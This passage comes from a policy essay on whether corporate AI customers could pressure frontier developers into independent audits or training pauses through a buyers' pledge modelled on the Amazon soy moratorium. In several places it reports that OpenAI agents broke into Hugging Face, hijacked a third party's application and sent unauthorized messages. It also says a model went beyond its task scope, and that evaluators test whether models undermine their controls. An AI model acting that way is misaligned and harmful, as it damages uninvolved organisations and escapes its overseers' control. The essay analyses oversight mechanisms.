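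So 40 is an ambitious figure for the signatories' share, because campaigners would have to sign up customers responsible for more than half of the spending by those 11,900 companies. They also wouldn't know which customers to approach first, since Anthropic does not name its largest ones. Greenpeace, by contrast, could easily identify McDonald's as a target.

Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models, are the closest equivalent to the soy traders. In the first nine months of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through them. If both refused to carry a blacklisted developer, the effect would be much greater than anything the five largest customers could achieve, at least until customers signed up with Anthropic directly. But Google sells its own models, and a company that drops a competitor's product on safety grounds will have trouble convincing a court of its motives. Buyers could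 still write the pledge's condition into their cloud contracts. Otherwise a signatory could stop buying from Anthropic directly and keep using its models through Amazon.

The one-third switching figure is a guess. ITPro reports that in a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. This suggests that many signatories could not leave quickly, although a pledge could give them a few months. Something like a trial run took place in the summer of 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the company could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of a software company, told ITPro that teams that had planned for such a loss barely noticed, while the others scrambled.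 This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that switching is practical for companies that prepare.

Losing 13% of its revenue would hurt Anthropic more than it sounds. Usage fees, which customers can stop paying at any time, made up 83% of revenue in the first half of the year, but the company can't cancel its computing contracts as easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, considers this mismatch a threat to its margins. In the third quarter, a 13% loss would have come to about $2.2 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue, so the loss would have wiped out that profit if costs had stayed the same.

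But Anthropic, unlike an Amazon soy farmer, was growing so fast that it would soon have replaced the customers. At 45% a quarter, its revenue would have returned to the old level in about five weeks. Revenue would still have been lower than if the customers had stayed, but a manager might easily decide to wait for the recovery.

A pledge of this size could probably get developers to accept audits and disclosure, but not a long halt in training. Losing $2.2 billion a quarter would cost a developer far more than letting in a few evaluators. But that loss is smaller than the $5.2 billion by which Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter. If more than about two-fifths of that growth depended on new models, a halt that prevented such growth for one quarter would cost more than losing the signatories. The pledge would put even less pressure on a developer that earned more from households or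 governments.

### Who could check the developers

The soy working group could inspect a farm by satellite without asking the farmer, but nobody can watch a training run from outside. An evaluator needs the developer's permission, and at present the developer decides how much to show.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the break-in to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the training runs in May where the unauthorized messages began. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR could say whether the missing material was important. METR reports that OpenAI was very forthcoming and twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in the data. But the researchers also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their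 conclusions, but their admission is a good reason to want evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

METR says a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

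Developers have since taken steps toward this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun this work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them.

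| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
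| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them in training, testing and internal use | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Agreed separately |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what buyers would need. It covers the whole company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto the results.

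Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators get only the access that each project needs. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Goodfire, another of the four evaluators, will study models' inner workings mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

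Independence is a further problem, because the developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should do this job. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but a buyer could reasonably question how hard it would press a business partner.

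Buyers could deal with this by paying the evaluators themselves, just as the soy working group commissioned its own maps. If signatories accounted for 40% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, they spent about $14 billion with the company. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $14 million a year, enough for several teams the size of the one Apollo sent to OpenAI. The evaluators would answer to customers, and a developer that threw them out would lose sales.

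Governments may eventually provide a verifier. Audits under Illinois's SB 315 are due to start in 2028. A registry of auditors, such as California's, could help buyers find someone qualified, but being listed does not give an auditor access to a developer. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A Senate bill still in preparation would let the commerce secretary test models before release. Such tests could miss models that a company never releases, and would have missed the main model in the July break-in.

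For now, buyers could base their purchasing condition on September's White House accord and add the penalty it lacks. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord centers on independent audits and internal controls.

### Competition law

Anyone who wanted to stop an AI pledge could model a complaint on the cartel case against the soy traders. American lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading developers could count as restricting output, which competition law forbids. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat against challengers, according to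 NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

This argument is about sellers, whereas members of a buyers' pledge would agree on whom to buy from. American courts have treated some joint refusals to deal as illegal in themselves and weighed the benefits and harms of others. The legal risk is generally greater when the members compete with one another and control a large share of the market, as the soy traders did.

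A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats without breaking competition law. As described, this protection would cover only developers, not their customers.

Buyers could lower the legal risk by recruiting signatories from many industries, so that few were rivals, and by avoiding any agreement about prices or quantities. Each could write the condition into its own contracts and decide for itself when to leave a supplier, using facts published by an independent body. A condition on audits would be easier to defend than one on halting training, because a halt looks much more like a limit on output. These steps would not remove the risk entirely. Most traders had left Brazil's soy moratorium by the time the country's Supreme Court held it lawful.

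Smaller developers may object too. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but his point is fair, because an audit would strain a small company's budget far more than OpenAI's. Applying the pledge only to frontier developers would address most of this objection.

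A hostile government is harder to plan for. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, and Mato Grosso's tax law shows that a government can penalize companies that set stricter terms than its own. Federal agencies would also be unlikely to join the pledge, so it would not cover their spending. Buyers could at least make the pledge difficult to call sabotage by asking developers for the independent audits they promised in Trump's presence.

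### Few substitutes and easy leakage

Amazon farmers who stayed off newly cleared land had plenty of old pasture to use instead, but a company that gives up a leading AI model has only a few comparable ones to choose from. If every frontier developer refused the condition, signatories would have to break their promise or accept weaker tools. This is another reason to start with conditions that developers have already accepted in principle, so that at least two or three suppliers remain eligible. A few are enough, provided the excluded developer believes buyers will switch to them.

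If signatories stopped buying from a developer that was short of computing capacity, it could sell the freed capacity to customers without a pledge, much as suspended palm growers found other refiners. Households and small companies would also keep buying. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for a pledge because the company that trained one may not sell anything that buyers could refuse to buy. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its July agents. Signatories could agree not to use an open-weight model unless its developer had admitted evaluators, but everyone else could still use it.

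Leakage of this kind could do harm as well as cancel benefits. For example, customers could leave a developer that monitors its models badly and switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This would make misuse easier, even if the pledge's wording allowed it. Large companies do have alternatives, since Nvidia already uses its own Nemotron models for internal work and keeps Anthropic's for less sensitive tasks.

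Nvidia, however, was concerned about its intellectual property, not public safety. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* reports that Nvidia, Palantir, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and other companies might restrict or stop their use of the most advanced models unless Anthropic and OpenAI guaranteed not to misuse the companies' intellectual property. Part of the dispute was over a safety measure from June, when Anthropic gave itself the right to keep usage records for its Fable model for 30 days to catch sophisticated attacks. Customers objected, and Palantir pressed for a permanent guarantee that Anthropic would keep nothing.

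So big buyers are willing to threaten developers, which is encouraging for a pledge, but here they were opposing a precaution. Mowshowitz lists the dispute over stored records among the possible reasons Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter. If he is right, the buyers' pressure also had a financial effect.

Most corporate customers want better models for less money, and a slower developer gives them neither. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A bank that signed a safety pledge would also worry about rivals that didn't sign and kept using the most capable model on the market.

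Still, unsafe AI could harm its corporate customers directly, whereas clearing forest in Mato Grosso did not endanger McDonald's restaurants. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and on the way they took over an application that a customer of another AI platform, Modal, was running. Any company with computers could be attacked in the same way. Hugging Face is now in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Insurers and banks, which would bear much of the cost of a large attack, might be easier to recruit to a pledge than the technology companies that spend the most on AI.

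### The pauses that happened anyway

In 2026 developers took costly safety measures without any buyers' pledge. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Axios reported in August that one such pause lasted two weeks. ITPro reported that OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

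If large customers had signed a pledge in the spring, they would probably have taken credit for all of this. Compliance would have looked excellent, but the pledge might have had no additional effect, as was apparently the case with the mill owners' pledges in Indonesia. Developers had other reasons to stop. They had just seen their own models break into other companies' systems, state attorneys general were writing to them, and they needed time to build new safeguards.

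A pledge could still add something, because all the known pauses were short or followed a specific scare, and each developer set its own terms for starting again. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause alone. Customers could help by setting the same condition for every frontier developer, so that the careful ones would not lose business to the others. But it would take far more than 13% of revenue to hold several developers to a long halt, and a joint halt is also what competition lawyers worry about most. A pledge is more likely to affect how much access outside evaluators get. Developers have given them less than METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, and it would be easy to see whether developers gave more after customers asked.

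Proving that customers were responsible for any changes would be difficult. A researcher could borrow Oberthür's method from Brazil and compare developers by the share of revenue each earned from future signatories before the pledge. But his result was uncertain because campaigners had targeted so few companies, and there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. They also watch one another closely, and the same scandals and laws affect all of them. To know whether their pledge worked, buyers would need to record what each developer already allowed before announcing the pledge, then look for changes the developer had previously refused to make.
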